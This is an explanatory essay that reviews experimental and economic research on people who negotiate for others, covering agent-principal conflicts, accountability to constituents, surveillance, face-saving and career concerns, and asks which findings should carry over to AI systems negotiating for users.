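# What research on human negotiating agents shows, and how much of it applies to AI delegates

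## Negotiating for someone else: the basic ideas and why AI raises the question

Many negotiations are conducted through intermediaries. Lawyers settle lawsuits for clients, estate agents sell houses for owners, and union officers bargain over members' wages. The person or organisation being represented is the principal, and the person who negotiates for them is the agent, or representative. When one agent represents many principals, as a union officer does, those principals are the agent's constituents. Researchers have studied negotiating representatives since the 1960s, at first mostly through experiments, according to the review article *Negotiating as a Group Representative*. Theory developed more slowly. Mnookin and Susskind (1999), in *Negotiating on Behalf of Others*, objected that most theory still described two principals negotiating directly, although most people who negotiate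 do so for somebody else.

The question of how to negotiate for someone else now extends to AI. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a fair outcome. The newspaper cited two people who knew the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report, lists tasks ranging from haggling over a purchase and settling disputes with customer service to getting a better salary offer. The company was weighing how often an agent should check in with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid". It had also explored having the user sign a document that sets out the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow, which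 Colliander likens to a power of attorney. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Anthropic was studying what norms models should observe when they negotiate with one another. Claude agents had already traded books on behalf of Anthropic's employees, as the company's *Project Swap* (2026) describes.

Law firms are a sensible place to ask about negotiating for someone else, but it is not obvious how much of what they say applies to AI delegates, meaning AI systems that negotiate for a human principal. A lawyer who bargains hard but stays fair has a licence and a reputation among colleagues to protect, and may well face the same opponent again next year. An AI delegate could copy that lawyer's manner without having any of the lawyer's reasons for it. Some findings about human agents follow simply from one party acting for another, and those ought to hold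 for software as well. The rest depend on the agent being a person who has to earn a living and face other people.

### The terms, in one small sale

*Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) introduced the story to French readers with two AI agents haggling over a second-hand bicycle. A similar sale, with invented people and figures, is enough to illustrate the basic terms.

Marta is selling a bicycle. A shop has offered her €200, so she won't accept less from anyone else. Jonas wants to buy it, but he can get an equivalent one elsewhere for €260, so that is the most he will pay. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. The prices from €200 to €260 form the bargaining zone, the set of deals that both prefer to no deal. Neither knows the other's figure, and each has a reason to keep their own private.

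If Marta holds out for €280, Jonas leaves and the negotiation ends without agreement, which is called an impasse. Both would have been better off with any price in the bargaining zone. But if Jonas could have bought the same bicycle elsewhere for €180, there was no bargaining zone, and walking away was the right result. Counting impasses is therefore a poor way to judge how well people negotiated unless their reservation values are also known, and outside the laboratory hardly anyone knows them.

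When Marta and Jonas negotiate only the price, their bargaining is distributive, because they are dividing a fixed €60 and every euro one gains the other loses. Marta also has a child seat she no longer needs. She could sell it for €5, and Jonas would otherwise pay €25 for one. If she includes the seat with the bicycle, her reservation value for the bundle is €205 and Jonas's is €285, so they have €80 to share instead of €60. Looking for such trades across several issues is integrative bargaining. It still involves distributive bargaining, because they have to divide the €80. Hanycz, Farrow and Zemans (2008), in *An Introduction to Representative Negotiation*, therefore advise representatives to look for value to create while there is any and then switch to claiming it, since every negotiation reaches a stage where little more is left to find.

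Marta and Jonas can find the trade over the seat only if at least one of them is open about what they want, and openness is risky. Game theorists study that risk with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that if both are candid, they find the trade and gain €40 each. If both bluff, they miss it and gain €30 each. If only one is candid, the bluffer uses the information to take €60 and leaves the other €20. Marta then earns more by bluffing whatever Jonas does (€60 rather than €40 if he is candid, €30 rather than €20 if he bluffs), and the same is true for Jonas. So both bluff, and each gets €10 less than if both had been candid. Cooperation is hardest when the two will never meet again. Marta and Jonas probably won't, but two estate agents in the same town will, which makes it possible for agents to cooperate where their principals could not.

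### Why people send someone else

The standard list of reasons for using an agent comes from Jeffrey Rubin and Frank Sander's 1988 article *When Should We Use Agents?*. The obvious reason is expertise, which covers more than knowledge. *Principal-Agent Relationship*, a textbook passage that follows Rubin and Sander, distinguishes knowing the subject, as a tax attorney does, from knowing how such negotiations go, as an estate agent does. It also lists the influence that a Washington lobbyist has with particular people, which is really a matter of access. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School gives the example of a California writer who has never dealt with commercial publishers and would do well to hire a literary agent in New York.

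Emotional distance is also an advantage. An agent selling the bicycle Marta has ridden for ten years will not take a low offer as an insult, as Marta might. The Program on Negotiation recommends agents to people who have clashed with the other side before, and gives the example of warring factions that negotiate a cease-fire through representatives both trust.

Using an agent also provides what Rubin and Sander call tactical flexibility. An agent can say that an offer sounds reasonable but needs the owner's approval, and so gain a day to think. An agent can also make a demand that the principal would be embarrassed to make, leaving the principal free to soften it later. The teaching case that opens the book by Hanycz and colleagues shows an agent's tactics from a prospective buyer's point of view. Samantha Jones has had several cordial talks with a woman who is selling her house in Ottawa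 without an agent, and knows of one other offer. On Monday the owner's new agent phones to say that there is a second one, $15,000 higher. When Samantha asks the owner about it, the owner hesitates and tries to hide her surprise. Samantha concludes that the agent is bluffing to drive up the price and the commission. If Samantha is right, the owner stands to profit from her agent's lie, which she may not have wanted.

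An AI delegate could offer many of these advantages. It has no attachment to the bicycle, it can have plenty of information about bicycle prices, and it can always reply that it must check with its user. Contacts are harder to supply. The larger difference from a human agent may be cost. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School told the Financial Times that capable models could bring skilled negotiation to people who have never been able to afford a representative. She also warned that the gap in bargaining power will widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

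### When agent and principal want different things

Suppose Marta's cousin Karim sells the bicycle for her and keeps 10 per cent of the price. Getting Jonas to raise his offer from €220 to €250 is worth €27 to Marta but only €3 to Karim. If that takes another hour of haggling, Karim may prefer to accept €220. He may even prefer a sale that harms Marta, because he earns nothing if Jonas walks away. At €210, Karim earns €21 and Marta is left with €189, less than the shop would have paid her.

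The fee matters even if Karim is perfectly loyal. To end up with €200 after paying him, Marta needs a price of about €222, so the bargaining zone shrinks from €60 to less than €38. This should lead to higher prices and more failed negotiations. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* reports both for property sales through an agent, though they may have other causes.

Even the most ethical agents routinely face a conflict between recommending what is best for the client and what would pay them most, according to the Program on Negotiation, and research suggests that most of them don't notice it. Agents and clients can also differ psychologically. Sternlight (1999) writes in *Lawyers' Representation of Clients in Mediation* that differences between lawyer and client sometimes block a settlement that would have served the client, and sometimes produce one that a fully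 informed client would have refused.

Some of these differences help the client, however. Sternlight cites experiments by Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie in which lawyers were less prone than clients to certain "irrational" reactions, so a lawyer might persuade a client to accept a beneficial settlement the client would otherwise have rejected. Korobkin and Guthrie add that the more rational choice is not necessarily better for the client, who may care about more than the expected financial outcome.

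An agent can also have loyalties beyond the client and the fee. In *The Negotiator as Professional*, Farrow (2007) argues that lawyers bring at least four sets of interests to a negotiation: the client's, their own, those of professional ethics and those of the public. He cites Rubin and Sander's example of an agent who "wants to be remembered as a fair and scrupulous bargainer" by the opposing agent. That wish may cost the current client money, but it is also close to the quality that Anthropic was reportedly asking the law firms about.

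### Structural, incentive and social effects

Delegation changes negotiations for reasons of different kinds, and the reason decides whether a finding about people should hold for an AI delegate.

A structural effect follows from payoffs, authority or information, whoever the agent is. Suppose Marta overrates her bicycle, tells her agent to accept nothing under €270, and then can't be reached during a long flight. Jonas will pay at most €260. Her agent, whether Karim, a lawyer or a computer program, has to let him leave, even though there was a bargaining zone of €60.

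An incentive effect depends on what the agent personally stands to gain or lose. Karim's readiness to settle at €220 is an example. It would weaken if Marta paid him half of whatever he got above the shop's €200 instead of a tenth of the whole price, because pushing Jonas up to €250 would then earn him another €15 rather than €3. Reputation is also an incentive, to the extent that it brings in work. The Program on Negotiation's *Business Negotiation Techniques and Dealmaking* advises anyone who hires an agent to check the agent's reputation carefully, and agents who know that clients do this have a reason to protect theirs.

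A social effect depends on the agent's concern for approval, face or group membership. Karim might turn down €240 for Marta's bicycle, a price he would gladly take for his own, because he expects to be criticized for it at the next family dinner. The psychologist Dean Pruitt, whom Farrow quotes, thought that representing constituents affects negotiators mainly by making them try to please those constituents. He concluded that representatives will usually be less conciliatory than people who bargain for themselves because, unless told otherwise, they tend to assume that their constituents want toughness.

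Pruitt's explanation combines a social cause, the agent's wish to please the principal, with an informational one, the agent's assumption about what would please them. A principal can correct that assumption by saying what they want, which is roughly the remedy Pruitt proposed. An AI delegate might not want anyone's approval and still guess wrongly that its user wants a hard bargain. It might also behave like approval-seeking negotiators because it learned from their words, and only tests on language models can settle whether it does.

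An agent who refuses a decent offer may be obeying an instruction, protecting a bonus or avoiding embarrassment, and the refusal looks the same to the other side in each case. Researchers can separate these causes only by changing one while holding the others constant.

### What experiments and field studies can show

Most laboratory experiments on representatives have put students into assigned roles. *Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict* (Lingo, Fisher and McGinn, 2012) is a fair example of the method. The researchers recruited 108 people through advertisements at universities and randomly assigned them to speak for a town council or a logging company. Participants negotiated as principals, as agents for a team of three, or as whole teams. Everyone first prepared for 15 minutes in groups of three, so that agents and principals were equally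 prepared, and then bargained face to face for up to half an hour. The researchers set the payoffs for five issues. Both sides wanted the same thing on one issue and had directly opposed interests on another, while the other three left room for integrative solutions. Each participant received a fee for showing up plus whatever the negotiation earned.

Because the agents were chosen at random, any consistent difference between negotiating for oneself and negotiating for others must come from the arrangement itself, and because the researchers set the payoffs, they know which deals were possible. Chance still affects the results of a study this small, which produced 34 negotiations, only nine of them between individual principals. The agents had also known their constituents for only a quarter of an hour, and nobody's next job depended on the result. Experiments like this reveal little about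 the effect of career concerns unless the experimenter adds a substitute, such as a bonus that the constituents control. The lack of career stakes is partly an advantage for a comparison with AI delegates, because if students bargain differently for others than for themselves, career worries cannot be the reason, although embarrassment still can.

Field studies look at working lawyers, estate agents or union negotiators, who have real fees and reputations at stake. They can show how large an effect is in practice and whether it persists among experienced negotiators. But representatives are not assigned at random. Sternlight observes that lawyers are far more likely to attend high-stakes mediations than mediations of small claims. If disputes with lawyers settle less often, the cause may be the lawyers or the size of the dispute. Researchers also usually cannot see the parties' reservation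 values, so they cannot tell whether an impasse missed a deal both sides would have accepted or whether no such deal existed.

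## Accountability to constituents: when it makes negotiators tougher and when it does not

Researchers usually make students in a laboratory feel some of the pressure on a working representative by holding them accountable, as well as giving them someone to represent. Gelfand and Realo (1999), in *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, define accountability as the extent to which representatives have to justify their actions to constituents who will evaluate and reward them.

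In their first experiment, they paired up 102 American students and had each one bargain over the terms of an advertisement on behalf of a partner, the "manager". The points a representative earned became lottery tickets. In the high-accountability condition, the representative would afterwards have to write a one-page essay justifying the agreement, and the manager would write an evaluation and decide how many tickets the representative could keep. In the low-accountability condition, the manager would never see the agreement, and the two would split the tickets equally.

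All of these students had a principal and earned more if they negotiated better, but only the accountable ones depended on the principal's opinion. Karim's 10 per cent commission on Marta's bicycle likewise does not make him accountable, because he gets it whether or not Marta is pleased with him. He is accountable if he expects to explain to her why he took €220, and if she can do something about it, such as asking someone else to sell her car. Accountability also differs from surveillance, because Marta could watch Karim haggle and never ask him about it, or question him closely about a sale she did not see.

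An agent can be accountable for the outcome, the process or both. If Marta asks only about the price, Karim answers for the outcome. If she asks how quickly he gave ground, or whether he thought of offering the child seat, he answers for the process. Marta doesn't know Jonas's reservation value, so she can learn little from the price alone about how well Karim did. Researchers don't all use the terms this way. *Group Member Prototypicality and Intergroup Negotiation* (Van Kleef, Steinel and colleagues, 2006) uses "process accountability" for a setup that combines accountability with surveillance, in which group members follow the negotiation on their screens and hear the representative's explanation afterwards.

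### How much tougher accountable agents are

In early experiments, accountability made negotiators tougher. Benton and Druckman found in 1973 that bargainers who were accountable to a teammate conceded less than those who were not. According to Gelfand and Realo, Benton had reported a year earlier that negotiations between accountable representatives took longer, with more rejected offers and fewer concessions, and ended in more unequal deals. Gelfand and Realo also cite a 1981 experiment by Carnevale and colleagues in which both sides could have gained from integrative trades. Accountable negotiators in that experiment made more threats, committed themselves more firmly to their positions and ended up with less.

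Accountable agents may fail to settle because they lack the authority to do so. Roloff and Campion tested this in 1987. Their accountable bargainers made more extreme first offers, took longer, reached deadlock more often and were less satisfied with the result. Giving them authority to settle significantly reduced deadlocks, but they still deadlocked more often than bargainers who were not accountable. Limited authority therefore explained only part of the effect of accountability.

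Accountability can also change how people respond to a deadline. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) used a game with the payoffs of "chicken", in which holding out works well if the other side gives way but is disastrous if neither does. Under time pressure, people who bargained for themselves became less competitive and reached agreement more often, while representatives became more competitive and reached impasse more often. Perhaps an agent running out of time finds it easier to tell constituents that the other side would not move than to explain a hasty concession.

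Accountability also had drawbacks in a three-way negotiation that van Deemen, van Thiel and Bouwman (2017) describe in *Accountability and Coalitions*. They and a colleague asked 87 Dutch students to form coalitions and divide the points each coalition was worth. Players A and B could get 60 points together, A and C 40, and B and C 70. All three together could get 80, and a player left alone got nothing. The three-way coalition has the highest total, but it is always unstable, because however the players divide the points, some pair can do better without the third player. If they split the 80 points equally, for example, each gets just under 27, but A and B could drop C and take 30 each. To keep every pair from leaving, the shares of the three pairs would have to add up to at least 170 (60 + 40 + 70). They add up to only 160, because each player belongs to two pairs and so each of the 80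 points is counted twice.

Negotiations ended in a three-way coalition 89 per cent of the time without accountability, but only 37 per cent of the time with it. Four of the 60 negotiations with accountability produced no deal, which never happened without it. The average group score over six rounds, out of a possible 480, was 375 with accountability and 464 without.

These differences are large, but accountability may not be the only cause. Each accountable negotiator had a "viewer", who watched, gave feedback during a one-minute break, and finally held up a green card or a red one that took two points from the negotiator. The viewer also received a bonus of 30 per cent of that negotiator's own score, so the viewer gained from the individual result and not from the group's. Being watched, or taking advice from someone with that incentive, could have broken up three-way deals. Van Deemen and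 colleagues suggest that viewers might do less harm if they judged the process more and the score less, but did not test this.

The best estimate of the effect's overall size comes from Druckman's *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (1993), which combined the results of more than 70 earlier experiments. He expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. Across about a dozen comparisons, representing others had an average correlation of .24 with unwillingness to yield. That is roughly equivalent to 62 per cent of representatives bargaining toughly, compared with 38 per cent of people negotiating for themselves. Benton and Druckman's 1973 experiment found a somewhat larger effect, at .32.

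A correlation of .24 is a real difference, but it ranked only seventh among the eight influences that Druckman compared. Approaching the negotiation as a contest had an effect of .39, and so did preparing a strategy beforehand instead of studying the issues. Druckman took this as evidence against the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, who had argued that representatives compete out of loyalty to their group. In *Justice Turning Points and Bridging Research and Practice*, he recalls that his early work had already found that the situation and people's own attitudes mattered more than the role of representative.

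The figure of .24 also mixes two comparisons. Some experiments compared accountable agents with unaccountable ones, and others compared people representing a group with people representing only themselves. Druckman (1994), the journal version under the same title, lists representation and accountability as separate influences. Both had significantly weaker effects than the leading influences, and strong pressure to be accountable did not increase the effect. If fear of constituents were the main reason for toughness, stronger pressure should have made negotiators tougher.

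### Why accountable agents hold out

The usual explanation, which adds a step to Pruitt's, is that agents who assume their constituents want toughness also expect to be judged on it, and so resist yielding. For each step, researchers have found cases in which it fails.

There is good evidence that agents often assume their constituents want them to compete. Gelfand and Realo cite a 1971 experiment by Gruder in which representatives thought their constituents were much keener on winning than they were. In another experiment, Benton and Druckman gave some accountable representatives cooperative instructions, some competitive instructions and some none. Those without instructions behaved much like those told to compete, setting competitive goals and rejecting more offers.

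However, this early research mainly studied white, middle-class Americans. Gelfand and Realo suspected that accountability makes people do whatever they believe is proper, which for such Americans usually means competing. They used 16 questions to measure how "collectivist" their students were, meaning how far the students saw themselves as part of a group rather than as separate individuals. Among accountable pairs, the more collectivist ones were more willing to concede, described their own behaviour as more cooperative and earned more points. When nobody would judge the agreement, the less collectivist pairs were more cooperative and did better.

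This difference is between individuals rather than nations. In a second study, 109 students in the United States and Estonia predicted how a similar negotiation would go. The Estonians were no more collectivist than the Americans, but students in either country who scored high on collectivism again expected more cooperation when they were accountable. Gelfand and Realo could only measure collectivism, not assign it, so a related trait may have been responsible. Everyone in the first experiment also faced an opponent of the same ethnic background, and the two researchers think that collectivists might well compete when they are accountable for a negotiation with outsiders.

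Agents also care how their constituents judge them. Gelfand and Realo mention a 1978 experiment by Adelberg and Batson in which people had to allocate help on behalf of others. Those who were accountable tended to choose a rule they thought would please their constituents over the rule that would help the most. Van Kleef and colleagues expected representatives whose place in the group is insecure to be the most eager to please.

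Australian students took a sham personality test that divided them into two types. Some learned that they were near-perfect examples of their type, and others that they only just belonged to it and that one or two different answers would have put them in the other type. Each student then represented their group in a negotiation against a computer posing as the other side's representative. With every offer, they could send a ready-made message that was either friendly ("I hope that this offer is good for you") or tough ("take it or leave it").

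In the first experiment, with 114 students, marginal members sent more competitive and fewer cooperative messages than typical members, but only if they were accountable. Their demands were no higher. In the second, with 110 students, everyone was accountable, and the researchers told some groups that they were unusually creative and others that they were below average. Marginal members again sent more competitive messages, an average of 1.9 over six rounds compared with 1.1 for typical members. They also made higher demands, but only if they had been told that their group was creative, and the result for demands only just reached statistical significance.

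These students faced little formal punishment from their groups, but they would have to rejoin them after the negotiation and explain themselves, and apparently that was enough to influence them. Van Kleef and colleagues conclude that marginal members wanted acceptance, but note that they did not measure anyone's motives. Sending tough messages also let these members look loyal with less risk of an impasse than making tough demands.

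Roloff and Campion found something similar for self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to how it will look to others. For the most part, the trait was related to people's offers only when they were accountable. Under accountability, high self-monitors began closer to their group's position than other people did but departed further from it in their final offers. This fits an agent who opens loyally and then makes the concessions a deal requires.

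An agent who strongly wants approval may still yield. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt called accountability "a two-edged sword" in the title of a 1984 article. Their representatives approached the negotiation cooperatively and yielded more than people who were not representing anyone. In Druckman's analysis this effect is −.46, the only negative effect in the category, and leaving it out raises the average from .24 to .30. In a companion article, Ben-Yoav and Pruitt reported that people who expected to cooperate with the other side in future took more interest in its needs and reached better joint outcomes. Such an agent may think that constituents will prefer a working relationship to a show of strength.

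### Hawkish and dovish constituents

If agents are guessing at what their constituents want, constituents should be able to change the agents' behaviour by stating what they want. Researchers examined this in four experiments with constituents who were either "hawkish", urging their representative to compete, or "dovish", urging cooperation.

In the first experiment, 186 participants, mostly students, negotiated an employment contract in pairs by online chat, representing either a union or management. Each had first read three messages, supposedly from their constituents, that were either all hawkish or all dovish. Within a pair, both members had hawkish constituents or both had dovish ones. Participants could win a €30 bonus if their constituents approved of the agreement.

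Each pair negotiated two versions of the contract, one distributive and one integrative. In the integrative version, four of the five issues mattered more to one side than to the other. Each side earned 645 points if they met in the middle on every issue, and 810 if each gave way on the issues it cared less about.

Hawkish pairs failed to agree on the integrative contract 13 times and dovish pairs only four times. Representatives of doves averaged about 673 points and representatives of hawks 634. Hawkish instructions seem to have lowered scores mainly by preventing agreements, and probably not by making negotiators worse at finding trades. Each impasse counted as 495 points for each side. If the two conditions were about the same size, the pairs that reached a deal earned roughly 690 points per person whether their constituents were hawks or doves. Hawkish pairs also had more impasses on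 the distributive contract, 17 compared with 10, though that difference could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, with 220 participants, each pair had one representative of hawks and one of doves, and the researchers did not tell them that their constituents differed. On the distributive contract, the hawks' representatives averaged 651 points and the doves' representatives averaged 507. On the integrative contract, the averages were 764 and 576, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance but passed it when the researchers left out negotiations that ended in impasse.

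Put together, the two experiments give the average number of points that a representative earned for each combination of constituents on the integrative contract:

| | Other side's constituents are doves | Other side's constituents are hawks |
|---|---|---|
| **Own constituents are doves** | 673 | 576 |
| **Own constituents are hawks** | 764 | 634 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Marta and Jonas's choice between candour and bluffing. Hawkish constituents get more than dovish ones whatever the other side does, but when both sides are hawkish, both do worse than if both had been dovish. Constituents therefore have a reason to send hawkish messages even if they understand that cooperation would be better for everyone.

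The comparison is rough because it combines two experiments and individual scores varied a lot. It also depends on what an impasse is worth. If an impasse had counted as zero, hawks facing hawks would have averaged about 495 points, slightly less than doves facing hawks. The game would then have been closer to chicken, where being tough helps only if the other side is not. A union that can't survive a long strike is in a similar position.

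The researchers had expected that the prospect of meeting again would soften the hawks' representatives. In these two experiments it did not, perhaps because the second negotiation followed so soon that it looked like another chance to win. In the third experiment, 284 people in Britain (the abstract's figure of 248 appears to be a misprint) imagined being a lawyer negotiating a licence fee for a company. The fee could range from $500,000 to $2.5 million in steps of $250,000, and the other side had offered $750,000. Lawyers with hawkish clients demanded the equivalent of about $1.97 million on average, and those with dovish clients about $1.63 million. When the clients mentioned future business with the other company, the average demand fell from about $1.9 million to $1.7 million. Most of the drop seemed to come from lawyers with hawkish clients, though the evidence for that was weak.

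The fourth experiment, with 319 participants recruited online from many countries, used the same case but varied accountability. Some participants read that pleasing the clients would help their firm's reputation, and that the clients would fill in a satisfaction survey. Others read that pleasing the clients was not so important, that it would not affect the firm's reputation or their own pay, and that there would be no survey. The rest read nothing about accountability, but they felt nearly as accountable as the first group.

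Removing accountability had no detectable effect on people's opening demands, but it lowered their average reservation value from about $1.33 million, when nobody had mentioned accountability, to $1.21 million. With explicit accountability the average was $1.30 million, not reliably different from either of the others. The effect on reservation values matters because a limit set too high can lose the client a good deal, as Marta's €270 did. The clients' statements had a larger effect. Hawkish clients raised reservation values by about $150,000 compared with dovish ones, and demands by over $300,000.

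Real constituencies are rarely as united as these were. Steinel and colleagues found in 2009 that even a hawkish minority can make a representative more competitive. Their participants did not negotiate with a live opponent, so the finding covers what representatives try to do but not the deals they get. It suggests that representatives do not simply average the opinions they hear, so a union officer with a few angry members may bargain as if most of them were angry.

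### Sanctions, beliefs and approval

Accountable agents might be tough because they fear punishment, believe their constituents want toughness, or want approval for its own sake. The experiments only partly separate these causes.

The evidence that fear of punishment explains the effects of accountability is weak. Gelfand and Realo combined the manager's control over the lottery tickets with an essay and an evaluation, so any of the three could have produced their results. The licence-fee experiment likewise combined reputation, pay and a survey. Van Deemen and colleagues could examine punishment separately, because viewers gave red cards on about 30 per cent of occasions. Negotiators with lower scores received more red cards, but a red card did not affect a negotiator's performance in the next round. However, the two-point penalty was mild and negotiators had a new viewer each round, so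 a lawyer who could lose a major client might react differently.

The best-supported explanation is that accountability affects negotiators through their beliefs about what constituents want. Changing the clients' messages affected negotiators' demands much more than changing their accountability did, and representatives without instructions tended to behave as if they had been told to compete. Gelfand and Realo's results suggest that such beliefs are learned, and that people with different ideas of proper behaviour respond differently to accountability.

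But agents' beliefs about what their constituents want can't explain everything. Accountability seems to have raised reservation values about equally for lawyers with hawkish and dovish clients, although with around 50 people in each condition the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. If accountability only made agents try harder to do what their constituents want, it should have made the lawyers with dovish clients softer. Even clients who want a friendly negotiation presumably want a good fee too, and an agent may find a low fee hard to justify to anybody.

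Concern for approval could account for some of this. The behaviour of marginal group members in Van Kleef and colleagues' experiments is hard to explain any other way, since typical members had the same instructions and the same stake in the result. Unlike a mistaken belief, concern for approval affects only an agent who cares what the group thinks. Telling such an agent that cooperation is welcome may help, but the agent still needs to return with something that looks like a success.

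## Being watched: surveillance, saving face and the negotiator's career

If people are watching the negotiation, an accountable agent also has to look successful along the way. Suppose Marta stands beside Karim while he haggles with Jonas over her bicycle. Karim may hold out longer than usual because Marta, his principal, can see every concession and object to it. This is the effect of surveillance. He might hold out just as long in front of a stranger to avoid looking weak. This is concern for face, which requires an audience, but not that the principal be part of it. Finally, if Marta also has a car to sell, Karim may want her to think he is a skilled negotiator, which economists call a career concern. He may want this even if she isn't watching, since she can judge him by the price he gets, but what she can see affects how he tries to impress her.

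A union officer who bargains in front of members and then stands for re-election feels all three pressures at once, but the pressures have different remedies. Marta could end the surveillance by going home, though Karim might still worry about the stranger. She could end the career concern by telling him she has already found someone to sell the car.

### Constituents in the room

In the classic surveillance experiment, *Looking Tough* (Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton, 1979), negotiators whose constituents watched them used more contentious tactics and reached lower joint gains than those who bargained unobserved. Integrative bargaining is probably hard to do in front of a principal because it requires candour. To find the trade over the child seat, Karim has to let Jonas know that Marta has little use for it, and to Marta that may sound like giving away her position.

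*From the Field to the Laboratory* (Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, 2020) reviews the experiments that followed. Negotiators whom others could see made more threats, argued more and tried harder to raise their own status. They were less cooperative even when their constituents did not hold them accountable for the settlement, so being watched seems to have an effect of its own. Some of these experiments varied "visual access", which in this field can also mean whether the two negotiators can see each other, so part of the effect may come from facing an opponent rather than from the constituents' presence.

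The effect also differed between men and women. In work from 1986 that Putnam and colleagues describe, men relied on contentious tactics when constituents were watching, but without surveillance women were more contentious than men. If surveillance worked only by giving constituents more information, the negotiator's sex should not matter. Perhaps men and women disagreed about what the people watching wanted to see, much as Gelfand and Realo's students disagreed about how an accountable person should behave.

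### Giving up money to avoid looking foolish

In 1968 Bert Brown tested what people will give up to save face. In a bargaining game, a confederate of the experimenter followed a fixed programme to exploit each participant. An audience then told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others that they had looked good. When participants could retaliate, the humiliated ones did so more often and more severely, although it meant earning less. Since everyone had been exploited in the same way, the difference must come from what the audience told them.

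Brown later found that people will also give up money to avoid embarrassment before it happens, according to *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position* (Druckman and Rozelle, 1975). In experiments published in 1970, participants could earn a large payoff by demonstrating an embarrassing task and describing their feelings in front of a panel, or a small payoff by describing their feelings anonymously in writing. They gave up more money to avoid a panel that would evaluate them than one that would only watch.

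An audience can also make people defy a threat they would otherwise obey. In *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (1971), Johnson had 20 male students each play a nation's decision maker in a race across a map. They earned points, which were worth money, for reaching a goal. The best goal was worth 3,000 points, the next 1,000, and a third, which only the student could reach, 300. After the student's first move towards the best goal, his opponent, a confederate, sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went there. If the opponent carried out the threat, even a student who won the race would end up with nothing, so switching to the second goal was the sensible choice.

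For half the students, a man plotted the moves on a large wall map. Nine of these ten students gave in at once, and the tenth gave in after some initial defiance. For the other ten, an attractive woman plotted the moves, because earlier research suggested that male students cared more about how they appeared to women. Two of these students gave in at once, four gave in later and four never did. They also rated the opponent as more foolish and less greedy than the first group did. Johnson concluded that they saw the threat as a personal attack rather than an attempt to win money, and he recommended delivering threats in private.

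Twenty students is a very small sample, even for a difference this large. Johnson also assumed that a woman's presence increased the men's need to save face, but they may have been showing off instead. Still, concern about face also affects negotiators who aren't trying to impress anyone in particular. White and colleagues (2004), in *Face Threat Sensitivity in Negotiations*, found that buyers and sellers were less likely to reach an agreement that served them both when the seller was especially sensitive to threats to face.

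None of this shows whether a principal's presence matters more than anyone else's. To test this, Druckman and Rozelle recruited 196 students for a debate about religion. Each student learned that they had to argue for a position opposed to their own, such as that Jesus was or was not born of a virgin. They could choose a position closer to their own beliefs, but this would hurt their chances of winning. Some expected to represent a team and others only themselves. Half expected to debate in private and report the result. The other half expected their teammates, or the experimenter if they had no team, to watch and evaluate their performance as well.

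Students who expected an audience were more willing to argue against their own beliefs. On a scale from 0 (keeping their own position) to 1 (fully adopting the assigned one), they averaged 0.63, compared with 0.49 for students who expected privacy. Representing a team made no detectable difference, and the audience had much the same effect whether it was teammates or the experimenter. Druckman and Rozelle suggest that people's apparent loyalty to a group may largely be a reaction to having their performance evaluated.

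Some of the toughness that researchers have found in representatives would then come mainly from a concern with saving face rather than from the relationship with a principal. The experiment can't settle this, because the students only stated what position they would defend and never held the debate. It also combined being watched with being evaluated on the process, and Brown's panels suggest that the evaluation matters more.

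Negotiators can concede without losing face by accepting a mediator's proposal, because they can tell an audience that the idea came from someone neutral. Pruitt and Johnson found in 1970 that a strong need to save face made agreement less likely unless an outsider intervened.

### The career-concerns model

Economists have also studied agents who care about their reputation for skill rather than about embarrassment. *Career Concerns of Bargainers* (Fingleton and Raith, 2005) models a seller and a buyer who each send an agent to bargain. Some agents are skilled, meaning they are better at finding out the other side's reservation value. Neither principal knows the other side's reservation value or whether their own agent is skilled. Each agent wants to seem skilled to their own principal.

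Skilled agents find out whether the other side has room to give way, and they bid aggressively when it does and softly when it does not. Unskilled agents don't know whether the other side has room, and they try to pass for skilled by choosing between aggressive and soft bids at random.

A simplified version of Marta's sale shows why unskilled agents randomize. Suppose she thinks Jonas is equally likely to pay up to €260 or up to €220, and that half of all agents are skilled. A skilled agent discovers Jonas's limit and asks for €250 or €210 accordingly. If unskilled agents always played safe and asked for €210, then out of 100 agents, 25 would ask for €250, all of them skilled. The other 75 would ask for €210, and only 25 of those would be skilled. Marta would be certain that an agent who asked for €250 was skilled, but would think an agent who asked for €210 had only a one-in-three chance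 of being skilled. Every unskilled agent would then be tempted to ask for €250. But if they all did, only skilled agents would ask for €210, so asking for €210 would make an agent look more skilled. Because neither price can always be the better choice for an unskilled agent who wants to look skilled, unskilled agents sometimes ask for €250 and sometimes for €210.

Fingleton and Raith then compare closed-door bargaining, where principals see only the outcome, with open-door bargaining, where they also see the whole negotiation. Agents always bargain more aggressively with open doors. If Marta hears only that there was no sale, she can't give Karim credit for asking boldly, since he might have asked for €210 and still failed. If she hears him ask for €250 and Jonas refuse, she may think that Karim knew what he was doing and Jonas was being stubborn. She doesn't know Jonas's limit, so she can't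 easily tell good judgement from a bluff.

The posturing makes delay and impasse more likely, so principals may be better off not watching. This conclusion assumes that agents want to seem skilled. The model does not cover agents who take bribes or settle early to save themselves work. The effect comes from the agent's incentives, so it should disappear if the agent has no future work to win and no other use for a reputation.

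Letting constituents watch a negotiation can also make their agent more aggressive, even when careers play no part. In the model in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* (Perry and Samuelson, 1994), one of two negotiators represents constituents who must approve the final deal. If the constituents can also watch, they can end the talks as soon as the other side rejects an offer. They learn from a rejection, which makes rejecting offers more attractive to the other side, but the risk that they will walk out has a larger effect. The other side therefore rejects fewer offers, and the agent can ask for more.

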